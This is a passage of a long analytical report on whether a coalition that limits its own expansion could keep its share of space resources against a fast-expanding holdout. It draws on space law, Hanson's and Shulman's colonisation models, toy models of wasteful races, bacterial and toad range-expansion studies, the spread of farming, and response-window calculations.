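Accidental collisions in orbit could create fragments that cause more collisions, a runaway process called Kessler syndrome. According to the note, this is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion if cleanup and avoidance technology do not improve much and operators keep breaking the rules on traffic and disposal. Satellites would become far more expensive to operate. But rockets leaving Earth spend only minutes in the crowded region, so the cost of leaving would hardly change.

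Deliberate interference worries Forethought somewhat more, particularly if whoever was responsible already had a self-sustaining presence beyond Earth. It could make launches more expensive and delay them, but Forethought thinks a complete block is unlikely, and better shielding would make one even harder to achieve. Interference on the scale needed would be difficult to carry out quickly or in secret, so agreements to monitor launches look relatively feasible. The main damage would again be to satellites, including those that countries use to verify arms control agreements. A coalition might therefore keep its access to space but lose some of its ability to monitor the holdout.

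Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version of the same work, adds that there may be better ways to block launches than debris. The finding covers only debris. A first mover with a large lead in weapons might be able to block launches in other ways, and nobody has shown that those would fail.

### What the law allows

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have ratified, including all the major spacefaring ones. It bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty does not clearly settle whether a country or company may mine the Moon and own what it extracts, as International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* explains. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to fill this gap by making lunar resources the "common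 heritage of mankind", but few countries joined, none of them a major space power.

In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens and companies the right to own resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, which NASA and the State Department launched with seven other countries in 2020, also support extraction. Signatories accept that it is not in itself national appropriation. They also accept "safety zones" around lunar operations, meant to keep one country's work from interfering with another's. Critics say this lets countries effectively claim lunar resources.

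Membership in the Artemis Accords has grown quickly. Vietnam recently became the 78th country to sign, according to NASA, which said that the first 76 included nearly two-thirds of the Outer Space Treaty's signatories. China, which plans its own base near the lunar south pole, has not signed.

The Artemis Accords only weakly restrain even their signatories. They are not legally binding, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* notes that they cover only governments' civil activities, which leaves out companies and military programmes. The Outer Space Treaty is binding, but Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out that it set up no court or police force to enforce its ban.

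Under the American reading, a company could mine an entire asteroid without claiming the asteroid itself. It would own everything it removed, and no rule limits how much it may remove. The same applies to sunlight, since a company could put collectors around the Sun without claiming it. Dividing resources proportionally would require a rule about shares, and the Moon Agreement came closest to providing one. The United States and its partners have adopted something closer to first come, first served, which favors whoever expands fastest.

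Other governments dispute this reading. The National Space Society reports that at the 2025 session of the UN's space committee, some countries argued that national mining laws violate the treaty, while others defended them as lawful and necessary for innovation (NSS, 2025). A UN working group is trying to draft principles that both sides can accept. In July 2025, its chair and vice-chair published the *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), which still had square brackets around disputed words, including "exclusively" in "exclusively peaceful purposes".

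The hardest proposed principle to agree on concerns ownership. It would establish that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which is essentially the American position. *SRI Input to SRWG October 2025* (2025), a submission from Space Renaissance International, an advocacy group with observer status, lists it among the proposals on which the working group had not reached a common understanding.

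At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* in April 2026, the group's chair, Steven Freeland, said it would hold up to six more meetings before the next session and aim for consensus by 2027. The group would produce recommendations, which a holdout could decline to follow without breaking any law. NASA hopes to have a permanent base on the Moon by 2032.

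## Can a restrained coalition keep its share without stopping the holdout?

A holdout could start taking resources in space without breaking any clear rule. A coalition that couldn't or wouldn't stop it might still try to keep its share by expanding just as fast and postponing its own aims, or by defending its holdings well enough to deter attack and ignoring the holdout. How well either strategy would work depends on what gives competitors an advantage in an uncontrolled race through space.

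### Why the frontier selects for speed

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonisation as a chain of "seeds". A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, builds a colony there and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony chooses its own strategy, that technology has stopped improving, and that the process has run long enough for selection to take effect. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so whoever lands first owns the oasis. His reason is that it is hard to see how anyone could police seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

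Let R be the resources that a colony has built up for launching, C the cost of a seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. Then, at the edge of the wave, where every target is still empty,

expected number of new colonies = R / (C × A)

Suppose one in 100 seeds survives to found a new colony. A colony that waits until it can build 1,000 seeds founds ten colonies, while one that sends its seeds as soon as it can build 100 founds one. If resources double every ten years, the second colony sends its seeds 33 years earlier, and its descendants save another 33 years in each generation. The first colony's line has more members but falls further and further behind.

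A line that founds fewer than one colony per generation dies out, so the fastest strategy that can sustain itself only just replaces itself. At a stable leading edge, an average of one seed per colony therefore succeeds, however many the colony launches. Sturdier seeds are far more valuable there than ordinary ones. If the risk of destruction per light-year is constant, Hanson calculates that a million seeds facing half that risk are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, because halving the risk raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million.

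A colony at such a frontier has no leisure, because using resources for it would delay the next launch. In the later, less mathematical *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson compares the colonists' lives to those of wild animals and of people living at subsistence, though he thinks the colonists could still find value and happiness. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of our descendants well.

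### Expanding first and consuming later

In this model, the fastest colonists hold the frontier but not necessarily most of the resources. Hanson points out that most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the leading edge. He expects few colonists to stay there, and those who do to hurry after the others. This would leave large, quiet regions full of unused resources.

A patient coalition could aim for that interior. Assadi traces the idea to Carl Shulman, who in 2012 imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time, one to fill the universe with happy lives and the other only to spread. Shulman argued that the first would be almost exactly as competitive as the second, because it could expand at nearly full speed until it reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then turn to its own aims.

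Carrying those aims along would barely slow the probes. A self-replicating probe would need AI software, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge. Instructions about what to do after the race might add a billionth to this data, which would itself be a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman guessed that the extra load would slow travel by about one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the happier civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four days, behind.

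With that penalty, the faster civilisation would run out of reachable galaxies long before it could overtake the slower one. If the two started 10 light-years apart, the faster one would make up the gap only after 10 trillion light-years. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so only those within some billions of light-years are potentially reachable. In an infinite universe without this limit, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one and take everything beyond.

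Shulman's estimate leaves limited room for error. With a 10-light-year lead and 10 billion light-years to travel, "nearly full speed" has to mean a speed penalty below about one part in a billion. A coalition whose probes were one part in a million slower would lose its lead after 10 million light-years.

Hanson replied that he agreed with Shulman on one condition. Whoever controls a large fraction of the initial frontier can control a large fraction of the resources left unburned at the end, he wrote, provided they first compete as aggressively as everyone else and start using an oasis only when it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program a probe to be patient than to find a patient person.

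Mutation is still a problem, since a probe that lost its instructions to stop and enjoy the results might spread slightly faster. Shulman, like Bostrom, expected error-correcting codes to make such changes rare. An early critic of his argument objected that somebody has to fund probes that will benefit strangers billions of years later, and that the patient civilisation may have to use the resources it gains for defence.

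Assadi cites a more sceptical view from Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013). Tomasik thinks it is unclear whether Darwinian competition or the deliberate decisions of a unified government will determine the future. He notes that competition often leads to cooperation, as in multicellular organisms and human societies, which is somewhat encouraging for a coalition. But he expects suffering to continue even if large-scale competition ends, so a coalition could win the competition and still fail to produce the happy lives it had waited for.

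### Copying the holdout

Shulman's coalition copies its rival's strategy except for the final step. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is "flexible" if its owner can later use it for any purpose. If the assumption is true, a coalition with 99 percent of the world's resources can do whatever the holdout does and keep about 99 percent.

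Christiano meant this as a premise for other arguments, and he listed many ways it could fail. Some goals are easier to pursue because progress towards them is easier to check. Profit is easier to measure than whether people are living well, so it may be easier to build AIs and institutions that maximise profit. Large groups also find it easier to coordinate around simple goals. A coalition that cares about people has to keep them alive, which is a weakness a holdout may not share. Some values may be easier to argue for than others, whatever their merits.

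People who care little about the distant future pose another problem, because they will spend their resources now. Christiano argues that this gives their rivals a one-time advantage, after which the patient people can keep copying those rivals. For a large coalition, the loss may be small. If members holding four-fifths of its wealth consumed everything at once, the remaining fifth would still be about 20 times the size of a holdout with 1 percent of all wealth, and could expect to win about 95 percent of whatever was still unclaimed. If the coalition and the holdout had started out equal, the patient members could expect only a sixth after the same spending.

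Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value. Wei Dai also saw a problem in relying on AI assistants that defer to their users. Such an assistant may have to respect its user's mistakes, including a failure to copy a subtle strategy that the user doesn't understand.

Copying can also fail when one side minds destruction less than the other. Critics of the assumption have illustrated this with a game between two players, A and B, only one of whom can win. Each values its own victory at 3. B values any other result at 0, but A values B's victory at 2 because it would much rather B win than both lose.

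A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of victory and a 40 percent chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and if B passes too, each has an even chance of winning. Both players value their own victory at 3 and ruin at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B is less willing to accept A's. If A passes, B will press, because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and only 1.5 from passing. A can foresee this, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering. It therefore surrenders, even though it has the same button as B.

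### How much a race would waste

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates failures of strategy-stealing from wasteful races. In a wasteful race, all the players would prefer to use fewer resources, so they have a common interest in an agreement. "Locusts", actors that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, have no such interest. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, and would consider this a good result. An actor that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even making paperclips, could not copy the locust without losing the galaxy, and could not persuade it to stop.

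A toy model from an online discussion of Hanson's paper shows how much an ordinary wasteful race might cost. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by using up resources from the first. If one spends a and the other spends b, the first player's final holdings are

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

The first player gains from spending more until b/(a + b)² = 1. The players are identical, so a = b, which gives a = 0.25. Each burns half of what it owns, and they split the second galaxy evenly. They could have agreed to the same split while burning almost nothing. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1.

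The loss grows with the number of players. If n equal players share the first galaxy, each uses up (n − 1)/n² of it, so together they use up (n − 1)/n. Ten players use up 90 percent of the galaxy, and a hundred use up 99 percent.

Suppose that some of the hundred form a bloc and decide together how much to spend. Each outsider would like to spend more than it has, so it spends everything, and the bloc spends whatever amount leaves it best off. Together, the bloc and the outsiders burn a fraction of the first galaxy equal to the square root of the outsiders' share. In the table, each player starts with one unit and would end with two if they all divided the second galaxy peacefully and equally.

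| Players in the bloc | Share of first galaxy burned | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 percent | n/a | 1.01 |
| 50 | 71 percent | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 90 | 32 percent | 1.52 | 3.16 |
| 99 | 10 percent | 1.82 | 10 |
| All 100 | almost none | 2 | n/a |

A bloc of 99 prevents about nine-tenths of the waste, and if the last player joined, each member's final holdings would rise by only a tenth. But outsiders do better than members in every row, and the lone holdout does best, going from 1 percent of the first galaxy to 10 percent of the second. The bloc could hold the holdout to 1 percent only by burning everything the bloc owned, and it would lose far more than the extra territory was worth.

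The bloc's decision makes sense only if the second galaxy is the last. If more galaxies of the same size follow, and the bloc always plans only one galaxy ahead, the holdout wins 10 percent of the second, about 32 percent of the third and half of the fourth. Preventing this would take the patience Hanson had in mind, because the bloc would have to spend more at the start than the next galaxy seems to justify.

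### Does spending more buy a bigger share?

In the model, extra spending always wins extra territory, which may be false near the speed of light. Accelerating a kilogram to 99 percent of light speed takes about 6 times the energy contained in its mass. Reaching 99.9 percent takes about 21 times, and 99.99 percent about 70 times. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent makes a probe 0.9 percent faster, and going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent makes it only 0.09 percent faster, although each step more than triples the energy needed.

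Anyone with a Dyson swarm could easily power even the fastest of these probes. Even with the most efficient rocket physics allows, a probe that brakes from 99.99 percent of light speed without outside help needs at least 140 tonnes of fuel for each tonne that arrives. At perfect efficiency, a year of the Sun's output could launch about 13 billion such probes, each delivering one tonne. At that rate, a few decades of launches would provide enough probes for every star in the galaxy, ignoring shielding and losses on the way.

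One participant in the same discussion put the chance that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources at only about 30 percent. He pointed out that Hanson never estimates how much the colonists would use up, and that if they used only the starlight emitted during the race, they could consume less than a millionth of the total. He also doubted that selection would produce locusts within a galaxy, because probes could probably reach every star in one or two hops, leaving too few generations for evolution to work.

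The model's defender answered that players could put extra resources into more ships, or into warships, instead of more speed. Journeys between galaxies might also require more stops. Nobody has worked out the military side in detail, so a very wasteful race remains possible.

A race to expand can have a clear winner even if it wastes few resources. Over 10 billion light-years, a probe travelling at 99.9 percent of light speed arrives about 9 million years after one travelling at 99.99 percent. If first arrival determines ownership, a coalition that used the slower probes to save energy would lose nearly everything beyond its own neighbourhood. Launches that need little energy help the coalition only if it uses the fast probes too.

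### Holding territory against the holdout

With a strong defensive advantage, the coalition could keep what it already owned without matching the holdout's speed. Assadi's remote hunter-gatherers had this kind of protection until ships improved. They may have included the Andamanese, Indian Ocean islanders, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering.

Settlements around other stars might be better protected. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, since few invading seeds would survive the journey. He is less sure about weapons fired from a distance, which might make it feasible to destroy an oasis even when capturing it would take too many resources. Carlsmith is surprised by how many people tell him confidently that space warfare will favour the defender. If it doesn't, the coalition would face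 an arms race with rivals who might enjoy building weapons.

*Space Settlement and the Time of Perils* adds that distance can remove the reasons for fighting as well as the means. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. But it also warns that a misaligned AI or a harmful ideology could still spread between settlements as information, at the speed of light. More exotic dangers could defeat any local defence. Some physicists think empty space might collapse into a lower-energy state, and if a single reckless actor triggered this, the collapse could destroy everything in its path.

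Even perfect defence protects only what the coalition has already claimed. Suppose it owns 99 stars, the holdout owns one, and 100 billion are unclaimed. The coalition could keep its 99 stars forever while its share of the total fell almost to zero as the holdout claimed the rest, which is the milder of Bostrom's two ways of losing.

To protect its share, the coalition would need secure rights to stars that nobody had reached. It could, for instance, agree in advance on a region for each party. But somebody would have to keep the holdout's probes out of the coalition's region, or evict them after they landed. Enforcing property rights over unclaimed territory therefore means stopping the holdout.

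Assadi notes that within tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another entirely. No weapon will then be able to cross from one group to another, so whoever holds a group at that point can do as they like with it. A coalition that had stayed at home would have one group, while a holdout that had expanded without opposition could have every other group it had been able to reach.

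### Which kinds of restraint survive

A coalition can postpone consumption and still keep most of its share. The wait might be only a few decades if the race were just for the Sun's energy. A race across the galaxy would take roughly 100,000 years, and one across the reachable universe would take billions. Assadi doubts that people will give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future. But not everyone has to, as long as the patient members of a very large coalition keep control of enough resources.

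The coalition can also claim territory without using it. Its probes could occupy a star, take the small amount of material they needed to defend it and launch more probes, and leave the rest untouched. This would let members who wanted to preserve other planets do so. If they refused to send probes, the holdout would decide what happened to those planets.

Waiting to launch is riskier than giving the probes extra instructions. Shulman's civilisations start light-years apart, but a coalition and a holdout from Earth would share one solar system. If the coalition spent an extra year deciding what it wanted, its probes would arrive a year later everywhere, about a hundred times the delay from the extra instructions.

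Luck might make up for a short delay. If a journey took a thousand hops, and the time for each varied randomly by about a year, two equally fast lines of probes would typically arrive decades apart. A coalition that launched one year late would reach a distant galaxy first almost half the time, but one that launched two centuries late almost never would. If probes could fly directly to their targets, arrival times would vary much less, and even a one-year delay could decide who got most of the galaxy.

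A coalition that limits its growth because fast AI development is dangerous can't postpone that restraint until the race is over, because keeping up with the holdout would mean taking the same risks now. Carlsmith raises a similar problem for actors that refuse to lie or steal, and for those whose most competitive strategy would cause a lot of suffering. They can copy a rival's investment plan and enjoy the proceeds later, but later restraint wouldn't undo any wrongs they committed to keep up.

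## Do the fastest expanders win in nature and in history?

Nobody has seen a race through space, but biologists have watched bacteria, yeast and toads spread into new territory, and archaeologists have traced the spread of farmers across continents. The fastest spreaders usually take the frontier, but they are often not the fastest breeders. In some experiments, they are groups whose members help each other at some disadvantage to themselves.

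### The speed of a frontier

A population spreading into empty land grows mainly at its edge, where there is still room. In 1937 the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how fast such an edge moves. Let u be the population's density at position x and time t, and K the density at which growth stops. Let r be the growth rate in uncrowded conditions, and D a measure of how quickly individuals disperse. Then

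∂u/∂t = ru(1 − u/K) + D ∂²u/∂x²

The first term on the right describes growth and the second describes movement from crowded places to emptier ones. At the thin leading edge, u/K is close to zero and drops out. If the density there falls off as e^(−k(x − vt)), substituting this into the equation gives v = r/k + Dk. The lowest possible speed occurs at k = √(r/D), and a population that starts in a limited area settles down to it:

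v = 2√(rD)

The speed of expansion depends equally on growth and dispersal, and quadrupling either one only doubles it. Speed doesn't depend on carrying capacity (K), so a type that eventually reaches ten times as many individuals per square kilometre advances no faster.

Suppose type A has a growth rate of 1 per hour and a dispersal rate of 1 square millimetre per hour, while type B grows 10 percent more slowly but disperses twice as fast. In a shaken flask, the ratio of A to B rises by a factor of about 2.7 in ten hours. On a flat surface, A's edge advances at 2 millimetres an hour and B's at 2√(0.9 × 2), or about 2.7 millimetres an hour. B could grow half as fast as A and still keep pace with it on the surface.

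### Faster spreaders, slower breeders

The ratios in this example come from real bacteria. In *Evolution at the Edge of Expanding Populations*, Déforet, Carmona-Fontaine and colleagues (2019) studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which swarms across soft gel using a whip-like tail. Mutants called hyperswarmers have several tails, disperse about twice as fast as their ancestor and grow about 10 percent more slowly. The ancestor wins in well-mixed liquid, where dispersal is useless. On gel, the researchers started a colony with ten ancestral cells for every hyperswarmer, and the hyperswarmers took over the edge. While they were still rare, their share of the outermost millimetre doubled about every 1.8 hours. When the researchers put ancestral cells into a hyperswarmer colony, the ancestral cells fell behind despite growing faster.

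The hyperswarmers' position mattered more than their numbers. The researchers implanted them at various distances behind the edge of an ancestral colony and checked six hours later how many had reached it. In their model, the time to takeover rises in proportion to the distance from the edge but falls only with the logarithm of the implant's density. An implant 2.5 millimetres further back would have to be about ten times as dense to take over as quickly, and the experiments fitted this pattern. A coalition that judged holdouts only by their size could therefore make a serious mistake, because a small company with its own rockets may be closer to unclaimed territory than a rich country without any.

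The hyperswarmers' victory also depended on blocking the ancestor. If A and B grew on separate plates, the ratio of B's area to A's would level off at about 1.8, because both edges advance at constant speeds. Under the steady exponential growth of the earlier examples, the ratio would rise without limit. On a shared plate, B does much better because it reaches fresh food first and cuts A off from it. The ancestor still keeps the core of the colony, and Déforet and colleagues think it might catch up there after the frontier has moved on. Unlike the bacteria, a coalition that saw itself being cut off could plan a response and send its own expeditions around the holdout.

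### Winning the frontier by luck

A type can also take over a frontier without being faster at anything. Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, mixed two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that were identical except for the colour of a fluorescent protein. They put a droplet of about a million cells on a plate and watched it for four days. The middle stayed speckled with both colours, but the growing part separated into wedges of a single colour. In another colony, one colour made up only 5 percent of the founders, but two patches of that colour still grew into wedges that reached the edge.

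Although the colony was large, only cells in a rim about 70 micrometres deep passed their genes to the next layer. With so few parents, chance decided which colour filled each stretch of the frontier. This is a founder effect, in which the few individuals that settle new ground determine the genes of the population beyond it. As a round colony grows, its edge gets longer and the boundaries between the surviving wedges move apart. The wedges eventually stop squeezing each other out, which can make the effects of an early accident permanent.

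The same could happen in space if a few lucky launches founded most later settlements. But a bacterium trapped behind the edge cannot get past it, whereas a latecomer in space might fly past the first settlers, buy their claims or attack them. Luck would have lasting effects only if the first settlers could keep what they had, as they could if defense were much easier than attack.

### How a frontier breeds speed

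Expansion can also change the expanding population. People introduced cane toads to Australia, where they have been spreading across the tropical north for about 80 years. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) report in *Constructing an Invasion Machine* that the toads' rate of spread has risen from around 15 to 60 kilometres a year. If Fisher's formula applies, this fourfold increase required the product of growth and dispersal to rise 16-fold. Déforet and colleagues cite evidence that the toads leading the invasion have lower birth rates, so the increase must have come from dispersal.

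The toads at the front in any year are those that travelled furthest, so they breed mainly with one another and their offspring inherit the tendency to travel far. Biologists call this spatial sorting. Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010) found in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species* that toads from the front have more endurance than toads from long-settled areas but are no faster. Radio-tracking had already shown that toads at the front move more often and in straighter lines. *The accelerating anuran* reports that differences in how toads hop persisted among animals raised in captivity under the same conditions, which suggests that the differences are inherited.

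Some of the evidence is less clear. A University of Waikato blog post describes a study of 552 toads in which longer-legged toads tended to arrive first, but the correlation was only 0.34. *It is lonely at the front* found that relative leg length decreased during most of the invasion and increased again only near the front. Laboratory experiments have confirmed that spatial sorting occurs, but *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* notes that field studies have generally relied on less direct evidence.

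Sorting could weaken a coalition even if nobody left it. If every member accepted the same limits on expansion but some interpreted them loosely, those members would tend to reach the frontier first and found the next settlements. The boldest members of those settlements would then go further still. Unlike toads, a coalition could counter this by choosing whom it sends or by inspecting the frontier more closely than the interior.

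### When cooperators outrun cheats

So far, speed has come at the expense of growth, but experiments with yeast show that speed can also come from cooperation. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2013), Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues used yeast cells that release an enzyme to break down table sugar. Digestion happens outside the cell, so neighbours that make no enzyme can eat the products too. They called the enzyme makers cooperators and the others defectors, and increased the disadvantage of cooperating with a drug that slowed only the cooperators.

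In shaken liquid, the cooperators' share fell no matter how large it was at the start. On plates, it fell at first and then rose as the colonies spread, even in some colonies where it had started at 1 percent. When the researchers supplied glucose, which yeast can absorb without the enzyme, the drug made the cooperators' share fall on plates too.

Clustering explains the difference. The same chance sorting that separated the coloured bacteria put many cooperators into wedges of their own, where they mostly fed each other and defectors could exploit them only at the borders. The wedges then competed for open ground. In one set of simulations, being in an all-cooperator group raised each member's growth by 50 percent of the defectors' solitary rate, while the act of cooperating lowered it by 10 percent of that rate. Cooperators on their own therefore grew 1.4 times as fast as defectors on their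 own. By Fisher's formula, their frontier advanced √1.4 times as fast, or 18 percent faster. Defectors invading from behind had only the 10 percent advantage from not cooperating, so they advanced at about 27 percent of the speed of the cooperators' frontier.

*Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation* (Datta, Korolev and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar effect in yeast. Cooperators became more common at the front and could outrun an invading wave of defectors. In *The Fate of Cooperation during Range Expansions* (2013), Korolev models this process and shows that cooperators and defectors don't always separate. When they stay mixed, the defectors slow the cooperators down and may spread faster than they could alone.

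These results are encouraging for a coalition whose rules make it grow faster overall, but restraint that slows the whole group is a different case. Suppose a restrained type grows 20 percent more slowly than its rivals and gets nothing in return. If it fills the entire front of a narrow corridor, faster growers behind it advance only half as fast, so it can stay ahead unless some of them reach the edge. On an open plain, rivals with their own stretch of frontier move about 12 percent faster than the restrained type and eventually close off the space ahead of it. Clustering protects restraint from cheats inside the group and from rivals trapped behind the group, but a holdout with its own route outward can still win.

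Cooperation can also collapse during an expansion. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly let swarming bacteria spread on solid plates, and cheats invaded. Cheats did not invade in well-mixed liquid, the reverse of the yeast result. According to Duke University, the bacteria make a slippery substance that helps them move. Cells that stopped making it could rely on their neighbours, and they became more common until the colonies could no longer spread properly. *Nonkin interactions between Bacillus subtilis soil isolates* reports a similar collapse in another species, whose cheats cannot swarm alone but can spread with a cooperating strain.

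The important difference is probably how well the benefits of cooperation stay within a cluster. Yeast cells can't move by themselves, so relatives remain neighbours. Swarming cells travel together, and a slippery surface helps whichever cells are on it. A coalition can keep benefits inside by limiting trade and technology to members that follow the rules, and it can police those members, as some insect colonies do. The yeast experiments suggest that it would also need other protection once expansion stopped. Van Dyken and colleagues found that the force favouring cooperators lasts only while the population keeps spreading.

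### Farmers and foragers

Among people, the spread of farming is the best-known case of a fast-growing way of life displacing a slower one. Farming crossed Europe at about a kilometre a year on average. Fisher's formula shows that population growth and ordinary moves between generations could have produced this pace, even if nobody planned a conquest or knew that a frontier existed. If a farming population grew 2 percent a year and people typically settled 35 kilometres from where their parents had lived, with 25 years between generations, its frontier would advance by almost exactly one kilometre a year.

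The formula leaves out the farmers' greater numbers, the advantage that Assadi emphasises, because K doesn't affect how fast a population enters empty territory. But foragers already lived on much of the land, and numbers mattered there. The hyperswarmers mostly took unused space, whereas the farmers also took space that others were using. The farmers' success is therefore better evidence than the hyperswarmers' that fast growers can displace established owners when defence is weak.

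Ancient DNA shows that the outcome varied from place to place. In south-west Asia, many of the first farmers descended mainly from local foragers, so farming there spread partly because people adopted it. Across most of Europe, early farmers descended mainly from migrants from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and mixed with local foragers over the following centuries. In Britain, the foragers left little trace in the later population. DNA alone can't show whether foragers who left few descendants died of disease, lost fights or had fewer children.

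Foragers also held out for a long time in some places. In what is now Denmark, people who lived largely from the sea kept foraging for about a thousand years after farmers settled further south, and they traded with those farmers. Farmers then quickly replaced the foragers. The delay suggests that good local resources can protect a slower-expanding way of life for many generations, but also that long coexistence is poor evidence of permanent safety.

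Foragers who took up farming left descendants but gave up their way of life. Similarly, if a coalition abandoned its limits to keep up with a holdout, its members would survive, but competition would have determined how they lived.

Unlike bacteria, foragers could plan ahead and bargain with their neighbours, but they couldn't coordinate across a continent. Assadi rejects Jared Diamond's description of farming as humanity's worst mistake because nobody could have chosen farming for all of humanity. The technology needed for a world government didn't exist for most of history, so the foragers' failure to stop farming is only weak evidence that a modern coalition would fail to stop a holdout.

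Modern states also keep some rules that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and looser rules could give them more energy with less pollution. Such choices may be easier now because most people live well above subsistence. If output eventually stopped growing while populations kept rising, incomes could fall back towards subsistence, and countries would find it much harder to keep rules that limit their growth.

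## Must everyone be covered, or is overwhelming power enough?

A modern coalition could coordinate across a continent, which Stone Age foragers couldn't do, but it would struggle to sign up every actor on Earth. Assadi finds it much easier to imagine a world government that nearly all countries join voluntarily than one that all of them join. Whether the few remaining countries matter depends on what the coalition needs them for.

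### Three meanings of "universal"

An agreement could be universal because everyone has consented to it, or because the coalition can enforce its limits on everyone, including actors that never agreed to them. It could also be universal in effect because nobody outside it has the means to expand.

Universal consent, universal enforcement and the absence of capable holdouts can each exist without the others. Suppose there are a hundred states, and all of them sign a treaty limiting automated industry, but nobody inspects their factories. Every state has consented, but any of them can become a holdout by cheating. If only 95 states sign, but they can shut down any factory in the world, they can enforce the treaty everywhere even though five states never agreed to it. And if those five have no advanced chips and no way to get them, the coalition may not need to enforce anything.

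Bostrom's argument for a singleton doesn't require unanimous consent. A stable alliance of leading powers meets his requirements even if smaller powers stay outside, as long as those outside can't compete with it and nobody inside can overturn its constitution.

Bostrom describes how such an alliance might form through war. Rival alliances fight over resources and compete for the support of anyone who has not yet joined one, and advanced agents may be able to prove that they have joined one side permanently. The winning alliance is then effectively a global regime, although the losers never agreed to it. Bostrom calls this a costly and risky detour and would prefer to reach the same result without war.

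In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom says that a world government joined by every country on Earth would still not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Selection could start again between the Earth and the colonies. Civilisations too far apart to affect one another could each have their own singleton, so a coalition needs to cover only the actors it could one day meet.

Consent might also come after enforcement. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough agents follow the code and can check who else does, the remaining agents have a selfish reason to adopt it. A coalition with 99 percent of the world's trade could likewise offer members a great deal, but membership would be worth much less to a holdout whose machines could already make everything it needed.

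Some outsiders don't need to be covered. Bostrom compares them to other species, many of which are useful to people and pose no serious threat. The dangerous outsiders are those that would reduce the total room for the ways of life that a singleton exists to protect. A restrained coalition could similarly ignore a monastery, or a country with neither the wish nor the means to grow. But a harmless outsider can become dangerous if, for example, a country without advanced chips becomes able to expand because somebody sells it chips or older chips become good enough.

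### How long does the coalition have?

A coalition that can stop every holdout today may lose that ability as a holdout grows. Suppose the coalition needs κ times the holdout's strength to stop it, and that strength is proportional to size. With the sizes and growth rates from the earlier overtaking formula, the coalition can intervene as long as

Ce^(gt) ≥ κHe^(ht)

Solving for t gives the response window, the time between the holdout's start and the moment the coalition can no longer stop it:

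t = ln(C/(κH)) / (h − g)

If the coalition starts with 99 percent of the world's resources and needs a tenfold advantage, its lead can shrink from 99 to 1 down to 10 to 1. If the coalition's resources double every year and the holdout's double every six months, the lead reaches that limit in about 3.3 years. If the holdout's resources double every month, it takes about 3.6 months.

| Advantage needed (κ) | Coalition doubles every 20 months, holdout every 12 | Coalition every 12 months, holdout every 6 | Coalition every 12 months, holdout every month |
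|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 years | 6.6 years | 7.2 months |
| 3 | 13 years | 5.0 years | 5.5 months |
| 10 | 8.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 30 | 4.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 months |
| 50 | 2.5 years | 1.0 year | 1.1 months |
| 99 | none | none | none |

When κ is 10, the window closes when the holdout has only about 9 percent of the world's resources. At the middle set of growth rates, that is about halfway through the time the holdout needs to match the coalition's resources. A coalition that waited until then would act more than three years too late.

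The coalition must also notice the holdout, persuade its members that the evidence is good, agree on a response and carry it out, all within the window. If noticing takes a year and agreeing takes another, a window of 3.3 years leaves 16 months for action. If the holdout doubles every month, a coalition that meets every three months could use up nearly the whole window before its first meeting.

Some acts of expansion leave the coalition no time to react. If a holdout launches a probe at nearly the speed of light, the coalition can't catch it with an equally fast probe launched a year later. It would have to stop the launch or have defences at the destination.

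### Speeding up when a holdout appears

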